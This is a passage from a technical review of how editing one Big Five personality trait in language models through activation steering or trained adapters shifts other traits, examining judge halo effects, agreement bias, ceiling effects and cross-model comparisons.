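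Zhang and colleagues see these changes as a success. They call the effect functional faithfulness, meaning that changing one feature also brings the wider behaviour that psychologists associate with the trait. By this standard, a model edited to be more extraverted is a more faithful extravert if it also pays less attention to detail. Someone who wants to adjust extraversion alone would see the reduced attention to detail as a side effect to remove, so the two views differ partly in what they count as a successful edit.

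Some steering techniques don't move the target trait reliably enough for their effects on other traits to be compared. In *Not Neurotic Enough!*, Sheta compared several interventions on small Llama models and found that only activation addition, the form of steering described earlier, could reliably raise and lower all five traits. *The Steerable Self*, which appears to describe the same study, reports that activation addition raised judge scores by about 25% at the best layer. Steering along a classifier's direction and directional ablation, which removes a direction from the activations, were less reliable.

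### Does a well-designed set of traits remove the problem?

*Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, takes a position between the view that traits move together and the view that side effects are small. It argues that the traits' independence comes mainly from the design of the trait set rather than from the model. Psychologists developed the Big Five partly to separate kinds of behaviour that vary independently, so the vectors for these traits should overlap less than those for an improvised list.

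The paper compares three sets of traits in three model families. It measures how independent the vectors in each set are by their effective rank, which is roughly the number of separate directions they use, as a percentage of the maximum possible. The Big Five and the Myers-Briggs types scored 97% to 99%, and an improvised set scored 85%. The order was the same across models, so the choice of traits evidently affects how independent the vectors are.

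A high effective rank can hide a good deal of overlap, though. The measure has more than one definition, and they give quite different results for five vectors with equal overlap:

| Typical cosine between the vectors | Effective rank from singular values | Effective rank from squared singular values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | over 99% | 97% |
| 0.29 | 97% | about 87% |
| 0.42 | 94% | 76% |

The last row matches the typical overlap between the vectors from Bhandari and colleagues, who describe it as a shared subspace. Under the first definition, their geometry and the workshop paper's could be fairly similar, at 94% and 97%, even though the two papers describe it in opposite terms. Under the second definition, the geometries do differ.

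If the gap is real, the choice of framework can't explain it, because both teams used the Big Five. *PERSONA* also used the Big Five, and some of its cosines exceed 0.7. A more plausible explanation is the text that defines each trait. The Qwen results support this, since two Big Five descriptions of extraversion had opposite effects on agreeableness.

Making the vectors perpendicular hardly changed behaviour, so the workshop paper concludes that geometry alone can't predict how traits will interact. This fits the finding that traits still moved together in Llama and Ministral after orthogonalisation, and it weakens the practical case for relying on a well-designed framework. A developer could have five perpendicular vectors and still need to test all 20 off-target effects. Developers could instead accept the dependence and model it. In *Shaping Personality of Large Language Models*, Huang,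 Saxena and Zhao use a linear model of how the traits depend on one another when they set a personality profile.

### What the model contributes

The Qwen project ran two control experiments to help separate the model's contribution from that of the training text. In one, the project trained each adapter on another trait's data but kept the original trait's name. The adapters' positions followed the data they had learned from, and matching them to the right data recovered the original factors almost perfectly. In the other, the project swapped the preferred and rejected replies in half of each adapter's training pairs, and no factors emerged. The Big Five pattern therefore depends on text that consistently describes the traits, and the model doesn't impose it on just any training data.

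The traits are arranged similarly when the same descriptions are used as prompts. The project gave the unedited model each description as an instruction and recorded the change in its activations. The similarities between traits in these activation changes correlated at 0.70 with the similarities between the trained adapters. The activation shifts from training and prompting had a cosine of 0.60 for the same trait, compared with 0.34 for different traits. *Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* treats this as evidence for a shared structure, but a cosine of 0.60 is low enough that the two techniques could easily have different side effects.

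The model must contribute something, because the descriptions get their associations from what it has already learned, but it is hard to say how much. Adapters trained on *Persona Cartography*'s descriptions moved their target trait most in all ten cases on Llama and eight of ten on Qwen, but the two projects also differ in judge, scoring scale and training stages. A clean test would require training the same descriptions into several models and scoring all of them with one judge. For now, a cross-trait matrix is specific to the trait descriptions as much as to the model, so a developer who rewrites the description of extraversion needs to measure the matrix again.

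## Do the other traits really change, or only their scores?

Measuring the matrix again helps only if its scores reflect what the model writes and does. But a judge may give a rude reply a lower conscientiousness score even though the edit didn't change how careful the model is. A trait already near the top of its scale may also strengthen without its score rising.

### Halo effects in the judge

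A halo effect, in which one strong impression spreads to ratings of other qualities, also occurs when people rate people. Replication Index's *when personality psychologists are high* (2019) argues that evaluative bias causes part of the correlation between Big Five scales. It cites as strong evidence a 2006 article by DeYoung, one of the researchers who had named Stability and Plasticity. So even the human correlations that suggested which traits might move together come partly from bias in the ratings.

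Judge models can show the effect in an extreme form when they score several qualities in one prompt. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024), GPT-4's scores for the coherence and consistency of a text correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human scores. Newer judges seem to do much better. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models scored school essays on five competencies. After controlling for essay quality and judge severity, the five scores still correlated at 0.26 on average, with a range from 0.15 to 0.49. When six of the cheaper judges scored each competency in a separate call, their median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16. On two sets of English essays, no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of two trained human raters, though Sunkavalli considers the comparison with people unresolved.

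The judge in the Qwen3.5-4B project, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gives each answer five trait scores, apparently in a single call. It tied for the lowest halo in Sunkavalli's panel, though that test used essays. Its scores also show patterns that a halo can't easily produce. In Personality in weight space's *Behaviour*, pushing Qwen's weights along a direction called Warmth raised agreeableness by 0.91 points per unit of strength, ten times the average movement of the other four scales. In *OCEAN dials replication (spider plots)*, the merged agreeableness amplifier raised agreeableness by 71% of the room left, while conscientiousness fell by 20% and openness by 24%. A halo from warmer answers should have raised those two scores as well.

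A judge can also assign a behaviour to a different trait than researchers do. *Factors and axes* describes a direction that runs from hedging to bluntness. It is built largely from extraverted and conscientious traits, but the judge scored it as agreeableness. Blunt replies sound disagreeable, so the judge isn't necessarily wrong.

Human checks have mostly tested whether judges recognise a trait, which is easier than measuring a small side effect. In *PERSONA*, the judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.91 with those of three experts, based on 60 ratings per trait. If the scores in that sample had a standard deviation of 30 points out of 100, the typical disagreement would still be about 12 points, while the largest side effect in the paper's cross-trait tests was 15.4. Averaging over many replies reduces random disagreement, but not a halo, which pushes the scores the same way every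 time. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) used an even easier check, with pairs of replies in which the judge had scored one below 20 and the other above 70. Two people agreed with the judge on 28 and 29 of 30 pairs.

Adding a second judge model doesn't settle whether the other traits really change. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) found moderate to strong agreement between Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3-mini on Big Five scores, but cautions that this doesn't show the models agree with people.

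### How a tendency to agree looks like a change in several traits

Questionnaires can be scored without a judge, but they have another bias, because many models tend to agree with a statement whatever it says. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) compared forward items, where agreeing raises the trait score, with reverse items, where agreeing lowers it. Once the scores on reverse items are flipped, people score about the same on both. GPT-4 scored 0.6 points higher on the forward items, and Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 scored 1.5 points higher.

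Unedited Qwen3.5-4B has a similar bias. Its average answer on the 44-item Big Five Inventory is 4.00 out of 5, with 4.64 on the 28 forward items and 2.88 on the 16 reverse items. Flipping the reverse items changes their average to 3.12, again 1.5 points below the forward items.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, write a model's answer to an item as

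x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ the trait, b the tendency to agree and ε noise. The sign k is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reverse item. An edit that changes only b will change the score of every trait that has unequal numbers of forward and reverse items. On the standard key of the Big Five Inventory, that means all five:

| Trait | Forward items | Reverse items | Change in trait score if every answer rises by 0.5 |
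|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 8 | 2 | +0.30 |
| Conscientiousness | 5 | 4 | +0.06 |
| Extraversion | 5 | 3 | +0.13 |
| Agreeableness | 5 | 4 | +0.06 |
| Neuroticism | 5 | 3 | +0.13 |

An agreeableness edit is likely to change other traits' scores without changing the traits themselves, since a more agreeable model may simply agree with more statements. Its openness score on a questionnaire would then rise even if its writing had become no more open. Its neuroticism score would rise too, whereas Bhandari and colleagues found that neuroticism falls as the other traits rise. Agreement bias therefore doesn't explain their matrices, which in any case came from written answers.

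The bias is easy to remove when a scale has both kinds of item. With R_f and R_r as the average raw answers to forward and reverse items,

θ = m + (R_f − R_r)/2  b = (R_f + R_r)/2 − m

Meyer and colleagues applied this to 56 models and 20,993 people, using a 300-item Big Five test. Depending on the trait, response bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% of the variation between people. Bias could account for a smaller share of an edit's effect, because these models had no trait edits and mostly sat near the midpoint of each trait, so their traits varied little, whereas a strong edit can move θ a long way. But five of the models gave the same answer to every item, including Ministral-8B-Instruct, which Bhandari and colleagues also appear to have used. A questionnaire with fixed options could not have measured that model's unedited profile.

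### Self-description and behaviour

The Qwen project gave the same inventory to each of its 100 adjective adapters and compared the results with the judge's scores for their written replies.

| Trait | Correlation between questionnaire and judge |
|---|---|
| Openness | +0.04 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.32 |
| Extraversion | +0.40 |
| Agreeableness | −0.15 |
| Emotional stability (questionnaire measures neuroticism) | −0.23 |

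The last correlation probably shows weak agreement, because the questionnaire score appears to be for neuroticism rather than its reverse. The correlation for agreeableness has the wrong sign but is too small to distinguish from zero.

The questionnaire also barely separated adapters trained in opposite directions. Adapters trained for extraverted adjectives scored only about 5% of the scale higher on extraversion than those trained for introverted adjectives, and no other trait had a statistically significant difference. In the judge's scores for written replies, the same two groups differed on extraversion by about 25% of the scale. Because the questionnaire showed such small effects on the target traits, a cross-trait matrix built from it would mostly contain noise and bias.

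Judge models and self-reports can also share errors. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote a questionnaire about habits specific to chatbots, such as unnecessary refusals. Self-reports had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the ratings that 151 people gave the models' replies, although people and judge models agreed at 0.51. On one factor, responsiveness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the judge models but only 0.18 with people. That difference is based on 25 models and one uncorrected test (p = 0.04), but it's still a reason not to treat a questionnaire and a judge model as independent evidence of a side effect.

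Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, changed models' personalities with prompts and measured behaviour directly. Asking 12 models to be agreeable strongly raised their self-reported agreeableness but had little consistent effect on sycophancy, measured by whether a model changed its answer to a moral dilemma after seeing that the user disagreed.

Han and colleagues report that a second prompt, for high self-control, raised conscientiousness and lowered agreeableness and openness. They got these results from a regression that predicts which prompt the model had received from all its trait scores at once. A negative coefficient for agreeableness means that, among replies with the same scores on the other traits, those with lower agreeableness are more likely to have come from the self-control prompt. The raw agreeableness score may not have fallen, so these coefficients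 can't be used as co-movement ratios.

Weight edits change behaviour in some cases. In *Persona Cartography*, the adapters changed frustrated outbursts and harmful compliance as well as self-description, but it's unclear from these results how much of each change came from the target trait and how much from the other four.

### Picking an answer and writing one

Steering can change a model's answers on one kind of test and have almost no effect on another. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, had Llama-3.3-70B answer a Big Five questionnaire as 406 fictional characters, then used linear regression to find the direction in its activations that best predicted each trait score. In the forced-choice test, the model picked five of ten statements, half extraverted and half introverted. Steering with the best vectors moved its picks from one group to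 the other, in jumps rather than smoothly. The researchers saw little change in open-ended replies, though they read these replies without scoring them.

The main results include no scores for traits other than the one being edited. The vectors for different traits were nearly perpendicular, but every statement in the forced-choice test concerned extraversion, so the test could not have detected a change in another trait.

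The way the vector was made and applied may explain the weak effect on open-ended replies better than the test format does. Frising and Balcells added the vector only at the last token of the prompt. The model picks from a list almost immediately after that, but in a long reply the effect has more time to fade. The type of vector could also matter, because *The Steerable Self* found that vectors made by subtracting averages reliably changed how judges rated the text, while classifier directions didn't. Regression directions are closer to classifier directions.

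A character description in the prompt can also override an edit. When the prompt described an extraverted character, the model kept choosing extraverted statements at every steering strength. A developer whose product already includes a character description may therefore see much smaller effects, on both the target trait and the others, than those in a matrix measured without one.

Even two self-report formats can give different results. Contreras measured the same tendencies with direct statements and with four-option scenarios, and the two rankings of the 25 models were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. The multiple-choice results for five of the six models in *Persona Cartography* therefore can't substitute for scores of what the edited models write.

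### Changes caused by the training itself

*Persona Cartography*'s control adapter changed mistaken apologies almost as much as the agreeableness amplifier did. It also affected how much frustration Gemma-3-27B showed over impossible puzzles. Without the control, a reader would naturally attribute the amplifier's whole effect on apologies to agreeableness. The researchers suspect that the control's instruction not to vary on any trait, or another part of the training, alters the model's replies.

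Where a study has no control edit, comparing its amplifier with its suppressor is a rough substitute. The dedicated extraversion amplifier for Qwen raises extraversion by 1.84 and lowers conscientiousness by 1.61, a ratio of −0.87. The suppressor lowers extraversion by 0.66 and also lowers conscientiousness, by 0.41. Conscientiousness therefore falls by about 1.0 point on average across the two edits, whichever way extraversion moves, and the remaining 0.6 of the amplifier's drop depends on the direction. In the high-minus-low contrast, which divides the difference in conscientiousness between the two edits by the difference in extraversion, the ratio is only −0.48.

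If training causes the shared fall, a control adapter should also lower conscientiousness by about a point. The average alone can't prove that training is the cause, because very outgoing and very withdrawn replies might both be less careful, but for different reasons.

### Ceilings, damaged text and noise

A scale's upper limit can make random variation look like a side effect. Suppose half of a model's replies score 7 for conscientiousness, the maximum, and half score 5. An edit then makes half of each group one point more conscientious and the other half one point less. The average score should stay at 6, but scores of 7 can't rise, so the average drops to 5.75.

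Many chat models start high on conscientiousness, agreeableness and openness, and low on neuroticism. Almost any disturbance would therefore tend to lower the first three and raise neuroticism. These shifts would match the pattern of a social axis even if the traits were not connected inside the model.

Ceilings can hide side effects too, as with *PERSONA*'s high starting score for agreeableness. On a multiple-choice test, let p be the probability that the model picks the high-trait option. A small push δ to the log-odds changes this probability by approximately

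Δp = p(1 − p)δ

The change is 0.25δ when p is 0.5 but about 0.05δ when p is 0.95. The same push therefore looks about a fifth as large at 0.95, even though p has not reached its maximum.

Strong edits can also damage text in ways that resemble a trait. When Zhang and colleagues steered a model towards neuroticism and asked it whether to text somebody an apology, its answer didn't address the options and repeatedly described feeling overwhelmed and stuck. A judge would probably score this answer as neurotic, and perhaps also as careless.

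Other damage is less obvious. *Steering, judging and the ceiling on both*, from the Personality in weight space project, reports that about 59% of the Qwen answers stop mid-sentence at the length limit. An edit that makes replies longer would leave more of them unfinished, and an unfinished answer could easily score lower on conscientiousness. The project also pushed the model's weights in 72 arbitrary directions, and a third of these made the model repeat itself on at least one prompt. The project counts such replies as damage before interpreting any effect on the traits.

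The ratings are also noisy. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had judges score each response ten times, and at least one in five ratings differed from the most common one. Repeated calls reduce this variation, but Sunkavalli found that they don't make the average more accurate. Updating the judge from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 also lowered essay scores by 133 points out of 1,000. A constant offset like this cancels out if the same judge scores the edited and unedited models, but not if a team changes judges partway.

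The Qwen project's trait scores are still noisy, as one of its own comparisons suggests. The project fine-tuned one copy of the model on examples of cheating at tasks and another on honest versions. The copy trained on cheating scored 0.39 points lower for conscientiousness on the 7-point scale. With 24 prompts and three checkpoints, this difference was not significant after correction for testing five traits (p = 0.11). About half of the 40 off-target changes from the dedicated trait adapters are smaller than 0.39 points, and each is based on only one adapter and 24 replies.

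### A design that would separate these explanations

Every edited model should answer the same neutral questions, with some relevant to each trait. The judge then has something to go on for every score, which may not have been true in the study by Bhandari and colleagues. It should rate one trait per call without knowing which edit produced the reply. A few more checks would distinguish the possible causes of an apparent side effect:

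| Possible cause | Check | Expected result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Halo | Compare joint and separate judge calls, and have people rate a sample | The side effect shrinks in separate calls, or people don't see it |
| Agreement bias | Score forward and reverse items separately | b changes but θ doesn't |
| The editing process | Add a control adapter, or a random steering vector of the same length | The control has the same side effect |
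| Damaged text | Test several strengths in both directions | The side effect appears only where fluency falls |
| Ceiling or floor | Use a prompt that puts the unedited model near the middle of the scale | The size of the side effect changes |
| Chance | Repeat the training with several random seeds | The direction of the side effect varies |

The test also needs enough prompts to detect small side effects. The corrected p of 0.11 in the cheating comparison implies a standard error of about 0.17 points with 24 prompts. Detecting a side effect of 0.2 points 80% of the time would take around 140 prompts, or 28 for each trait, before any correction for testing several traits. Testing ten trait edits and a control, each at three strengths and with three seeds, would then require about 69,000 judge calls. Sunkavalli, an independent researcher, collected 110,571 judge calls for the essay study.

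## Which pairs move together, and do models agree?

Blas and colleagues ran the widest comparison of models so far, applying the same procedure to 13 open-weight models. They used the same training statements, scenarios and scoring for every model, and tuned only the layer and strength of the edit to each one. Differences between the models' results therefore come mainly from the models themselves or from noise.

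### Thirteen models, one procedure

The 13 models are three from Gemma 3, three from the Llama 3 series, two from Olmo 3 and five from Qwen3. They have between 1 and 32 billion parameters. A fourteenth, Gemma-3-1B, was excluded because steering it produced only one valid result.

Blas and colleagues tried six kinds of steering vector. The one built from the difference between the average high-trait and low-trait statements had the strongest effect on open-ended replies in 89.5% of comparisons. For each trait and direction, they looked for the layer and dose that moved the trait furthest while the text stayed fluent. They then scored all five traits at ten evenly spaced doses from zero up to that one. On Gemma-3-12B, for instance, the best dose for raising openness was α = 8 at layer 26, so the sweep ran from 0 to 8.

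Each model gets ten sweeps, one up and one down for each of the five traits. Each sweep yields five series, where a series is one trait's score across the ten doses, so each model has 50 series.

Five small classifiers, one per trait, score the replies in these sweeps, rather than an LLM judge. Each classifier reads a reply of at most 64 tokens without seeing the scenario it answers. This takes little compute and prevents one reader's overall impression from affecting all five scores. But Blas and colleagues trained the classifiers on the same statements that produced the vectors, and Llama-3.1-8B wrote those statements for every model in the study. If Llama writes agreeable people as dutiful, that link affects both the vectors and the scores, and all 13 models could appear to share it. Agreement between the models is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, though the shared statements can't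 as easily explain disagreement.

As the dose rose, 96% of the 130 series for target traits followed a roughly straight line (an R² of at least 0.75), compared with 56% of the 520 off-target series. The analysis of side effects leaves out the other 231 off-target series. Some of these may have bent or levelled off, and some may have been so flat that noise hid the slope, so leaving them out probably removes many of the smallest side effects.

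### What the leakage scores can and can't tell

The leakage score was 0.7 for Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-1.7B, 0.6 for Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B, and 0.4 for Qwen3-8B. The score is an average of correlations, so it measures only how regularly the traits move together.

Blas and colleagues conclude from these results that the vectors affect the target trait most. The leakage scores can't support that, because they are correlations, which would be at most 1 even if every off-target trait moved twice as far as the target.

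Qwen3-8B's score of 0.4 is odd because the straightness test keeps only correlations of at least 0.5 in absolute value. One possible explanation is that some traits move the same way whether the edit raises or lowers the target. The formula averages the upward and downward correlations before taking the absolute value, so these would cancel, and the low score would reflect inconsistent side effects rather than weak ones. The score could also be low if the calculation treated missing pairs as zeros.

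### How often the human pattern appears

The signs of the correlations are more useful. Blas and colleagues checked them against the Big Two model from human psychology, which predicts the sign for four of the ten pairs. A language model fits a prediction only if the sign is right each time either trait is raised or lowered, leaving out any correlations that the straightness test removed.

| Pair | Predicted movement | Models that fit | Implied share of single correlations with the predicted sign |
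|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness and conscientiousness | Together | 10 of 13 | 89% |
| Neuroticism and agreeableness | Opposite | 9 of 13 | 84% |
| Extraversion and openness | Together | 4 of 13 | 56% |
| Neuroticism and conscientiousness | Opposite | 1 of 10 | 28% |

The counts match the paper's model-by-model results. The last pair has no value for three models, and the paper counts these as failures in its overall figure of 46% (24 fits out of 52). Leaving them out gives 49% (24 out of 49).

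The last column is an estimate that makes the counts easier to interpret. A correlation is usable only if both of its series are roughly straight, which happens with a probability s of about 0.96 × 0.56 = 0.53. If each usable correlation has the predicted sign with probability q, independently of the others, then the chance that a model fits is

P = [(1 − s + sq)⁴ − (1 − s)⁴] / [1 − (1 − s)⁴]

With random signs (q = 0.5), P is about 0.25, so around three of the 13 models would fit by chance. Ten and nine fits are far above that, but the four fits for extraversion and openness are not, so these results contain almost no evidence that those two traits move together. One fit in ten models is below the chance level, but ten models with random signs would produce one fit or none about a quarter of the time. The four correlations for a pair are unlikely to be fully independent, which would make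 chance fits even more common.

No model fits all four predictions. Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-4B come closest, with three each. Within each of the four families, no two models fit the same set. For instance, Llama-3.2-1B fits the two most common patterns, while Llama-3.2-3B fits only the agreeableness and conscientiousness pattern. Llama-3.1-8B fits that pattern and the extraversion and openness pattern. A pass-or-fail test exaggerates such differences, since a model can fail a prediction because of a single weak correlation with the wrong sign. Even so, a developer couldn't safely assume that editing a larger model from the same family has the same side effects.

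The single fit for neuroticism and conscientiousness, on Gemma-3-27B, is also weakly supported. Only 22 of that model's 50 series were straight enough to use, compared with an average of about 32, and the fit may rest on one or two correlations.

### All ten pairs

The Big Two model makes no prediction for the other six pairs, so the evidence on them has to come from studies of one or two models. Some studies of several traits can't be used because of how they summarise their results. *Memory Inception* (2026), which steers a model by changing its stored record of earlier text, reports the average absolute change in the four off-target traits on a questionnaire, so readers can't tell which trait moved or in which direction. For free-form replies, it reports an off-target statistic that is above zero even for the unedited model, and the researchers could not recover its exact definition from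 their records.

The table below combines the usable results. The Llama and Ministral columns give co-movement ratios from the matrices by Bhandari and colleagues in which the vectors have no linear overlap. The first number comes from editing the first trait in the pair, and the second from editing the second trait. Ministral has only one number for pairs that include neuroticism, because its neuroticism edit failed. The Qwen2.5-7B ratios are from *PERSONA*, with carelessness counted as low conscientiousness. The Qwen3.5-4B column gives only signs, from the edits that raise extraversion or lower openness, conscientiousness or emotional stability. A plus means the two traits moved in the same direction.

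| Pair | Llama-3-8B | Ministral-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3.5-4B | Blas: models that fit | Does the sign hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness, neuroticism | −0.85, −0.96 | −0.84 | | − or 0 | 9 of 13 | Mostly |
| Agreeableness, conscientiousness | +0.76, +0.89 | +0.20, +0.82 | | Mixed | 10 of 13 | Mostly |
| Conscientiousness, neuroticism | −0.69, −0.77 | −0.64 | −0.18 (neuroticism edited) | − | 1 of 10 | Only with LLM judges |
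| Openness, neuroticism | −1.03, −0.42 | −0.81 | −0.01, −0.01 | − | | Size varies too much to say |
| Openness, conscientiousness | +0.66, +0.50 | +0.74, +0.45 | −0.03 (openness edited) | + | | Unclear |
| Openness, agreeableness | +0.93, +0.79 | +0.90, +0.72 | | + | | Unclear |
| Openness, extraversion | +1.03, +0.63 | +0.87, +0.73 | | Mixed | 4 of 13 | No |
| Extraversion, neuroticism | −0.83, −0.50 | −0.50 | | Mixed | | No |
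| Extraversion, agreeableness | +0.42, +0.66 | +0.92, +0.80 | +0.01, +0.15 | Mixed | | Depends on the description |
| Extraversion, conscientiousness | −0.13, −0.38 | +0.66, +0.27 | | Mostly − | | No |

Results agree more often on the direction in which other traits move than on how far they move. Raising neuroticism lowers conscientiousness about four times as far on Llama as on Qwen2.5-7B, relative to the change in neuroticism. Openness and neuroticism are tightly linked in one study and almost unconnected in another. So a ratio from one study is a poor estimate of the effect's size elsewhere, even where its sign is likely to be right.

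Some signs in the Qwen3.5-4B column also deserve less weight than others, because conscientiousness and openness fell on that model after every edit to another trait, whether the edit raised or lowered that trait. This general decline would make openness and conscientiousness look positively linked when either is lowered, and it would make both look negatively linked to neuroticism when an edit raises neuroticism.

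### The steadiest pairs

Agreeableness and neuroticism have the best-supported link. A model that becomes more anxious usually becomes less kind, and one that becomes kinder usually becomes calmer. The link is negative in both matrices from Bhandari and colleagues, in nine of the 13 models from Blas and colleagues, and in three of the four versions of the Qwen3.5-4B edit; in the fourth version, agreeableness did not move. Part of the link comes from the definition of neuroticism, which includes anger as a facet.

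Even for this pair, the result can depend heavily on the method. Llama-3-8B had ratios of −0.85 and −0.96, yet the closely related Llama-3.1-8B fails the test by Blas and colleagues. Both results could be right, because in a high-minus-low contrast, a strong effect in one direction can outweigh a weak effect with the wrong sign in the other. Blas and colleagues would count that pair as a failure.

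The link between agreeableness and conscientiousness holds in even more models, and psychologists find the same link in people. However, it is lopsided on Ministral and absent on Qwen3.5-4B, where the merged agreeableness amplifier *lowered* conscientiousness. The shared statements may also have strengthened the link in the 13-model comparison. A well-behaved person would make both agreeable and conscientious statements about themselves, so a classifier trained on such statements could easily confuse the two.

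Conscientiousness and neuroticism are the hardest pair to interpret. Every study in the table that used an LLM judge found that they move in opposite directions, but Blas and colleagues found this consistently in only one model. A general fall in conscientiousness, like the one on Qwen3.5-4B, would produce this conflict. If conscientiousness falls a lot when neuroticism is raised and a little when it is lowered, the high-minus-low contrast has the expected sign, but the downward edit fails the stricter test. Such a fall can't have been common among the 13 models, though, because it would also make the agreeableness and conscientiousness pair fail the test, and that pair passed in ten of them.

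The scoring is a more likely cause. A classifier that doesn't see the scenario has to score replies by their style, and worry can sound like diligence. "I would check the locks again in case I forgot" is both anxious and careful. In the facet list that Blas and colleagues use, conscientiousness includes cautiousness and self-discipline. Anxiety might raise cautiousness, while immoderation, a facet of neuroticism, should lower self-discipline. An LLM judge that also reads the question may detect that the worried reply never deals with the problem. Scoring the same replies with both tools would show whether the scoring is the cause.

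### Why extraversion changes sign

All four pairs at the bottom of the table include extraversion. Its link with conscientiousness reverses most clearly between models: the two traits rise together on Ministral and move in opposite directions on Llama. On Qwen3.5-4B, raising extraversion lowered conscientiousness in all four versions of the edit, and turning up a single extraversion feature in a distilled Llama model weakened its attention to detail. Most of the evidence therefore points to a negative link.

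Extraversion's facets can explain why editing it sometimes raises another trait and sometimes lowers it. Blas and colleagues list six: friendliness, gregariousness, assertiveness, activity level, excitement-seeking and cheerfulness. A model that learns mostly excitement-seeking should become less cautious, and so less conscientious. One that learns mostly assertiveness and a high activity level may sound like somebody who gets things done, and so more conscientious. Friendliness should raise agreeableness, but assertiveness may lower it, which fits the opposite results from the two descriptions of extraversion on Qwen3.5-4B.

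Descriptions of other traits can contain extraversion too. Blas and colleagues used personality prompts from earlier work as a baseline for steering. The low-openness prompt describes the model as timid and includes not liking to be the center of attention, which also appears in the low-extraversion prompt. Vectors built from these prompts would therefore move openness and extraversion together in any model. Similarly, the high-neuroticism prompt includes difficulty trusting others, and trust is a facet of agreeableness.

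Bhandari and colleagues used the same text for Llama and Ministral, though, so differences in wording can't explain why the two models differ. In Ministral, the socially desirable traits all rose together, while in Llama, the lively ones moved separately from the orderly ones. Either the models learned different associations, or the vectors, which depend on each model's own activations, captured different parts of the text.

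### Asymmetry

Editing one trait can move a second trait much further than editing the second moves the first. On Llama, editing openness moved neuroticism about as far in the opposite direction (a ratio of −1.03), but editing neuroticism moved openness less than half as far as neuroticism (−0.42). Openness also affected the other three traits more than they affected it. Edits to openness moved those traits 0.87 times as far as openness on Llama and 0.84 times on Ministral, while edits to those traits moved openness only 0.64 times as far as the edited trait on both models.

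The questions may partly explain this, since the judge apparently rated only answers to questions about the edited trait. A change in mood might show more easily in a reply about art or new ideas than a change in curiosity would in a reply about stress.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* by asking every edited model the same questions. They built a much larger cross-trait matrix of the same design, using 67 behaviours of AI assistants, such as thoroughness, initiative and concise answers, instead of the Big Five. They tested Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each steering vector, they generated four replies to each of 96 prompts at each of five steering strengths, and a judge model scored every reply for all 67 behaviours. Each cell of the matrix is the slope of one behaviour's score against the steering strength.

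Between a third and a half of the off-diagonal cells, which show how steering one trait changes another, were statistically significant. A typical significant side effect changed the score by 0.20 to 0.25 points on a 4-point scale, whereas random vectors changed it by about 0.007. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose its uncertainty more, but steering it to disclose uncertainty made it less thorough.

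The Big Five matrices have no such reversals. The two signs match in all 16 pairs that have a ratio in each direction, ten in Llama and six in Ministral. At the rate Ong and colleagues found, we would expect three or four to differ. One possible reason is that a single pattern dominates the Big Five results. In the Llama matrix, the best single pattern accounts for about 88% of the total squared change, compared with 20% if each edit moved only its own trait and all the edits had effects of equal size. Ong and colleagues also found a dominant pattern, from elaborate to terse replies, but it accounted for only about 64% of the variance. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because one pattern can account for five traits more easily than for 67 behaviours.

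Ong and colleagues checked whether their judge had created the pattern. When the judge scored the same behaviours in text from the unedited models, the largest pattern explained at most 10% of the variance, so most of the structure came from steering. The Big Five studies would benefit from the same check, because a judge's halo effect should appear in unedited text too.

Asymmetry also explains why the angle between two vectors is such a poor guide to side effects. The cosine from trait A to trait B is the same as the cosine from B to A, so it can't predict two different effects. In this study, similarity between vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. The researchers replaced it with a forecast that treats the edited and measured behaviours differently:

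M̂_ij = (W v_i) · r_j

Here v_i is the steering vector for behaviour i. W is a matrix, learned from ordinary unedited text, that estimates how a change at the steered layer will look a few layers later. The last term, r_j, is the direction at that later layer that best predicts the judge's score for behaviour j. Swapping i and j gives a different number, so the forecast can be asymmetric. The forecast got the sign right for 68% to 78% of the side effects it ranked in the largest tenth, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. It needed at most about 2,000 unedited replies, while measuring the full matrix of side effects took around 128,000 steered ones. Ong and colleagues didn't try it on the Big Five, but a developer would need only one steering vector and one predictive direction per trait.

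The size of a side effect depended mostly on the measured behaviour, since some behaviours shift easily whatever the edit. The Big Five matrices show signs of this too. On both Llama and Ministral, agreeableness and neuroticism moved 0.70 to 0.88 times as far as the target trait, averaged over the edits to other traits, while the remaining three traits moved 0.53 to 0.65 times as far. Agreeableness and neuroticism may move more because warmth and distress are easy to notice in a reply on any subject. On Qwen3.5-4B, conscientiousness and openness moved most instead, so this ranking doesn't hold for every model and scoring method.

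Ong and colleagues also report that similar wording in the behaviours' definitions barely predicts side effects, with correlations of 0.07 to 0.10. They infer that side effects come from the model rather than from the definitions. The weak correlation and the Qwen3.5-4B results, in which rewriting a trait's description changed its side effects, can both be true because the two studies tested different things. Ong and colleagues compared the scoring rubrics of different behaviours, while the Qwen project changed the training description of the same trait. Two rubrics can use unrelated words for behaviours that usually occur together, so a weak correlation doesn't show that descriptions are unimportant.

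### Larger models

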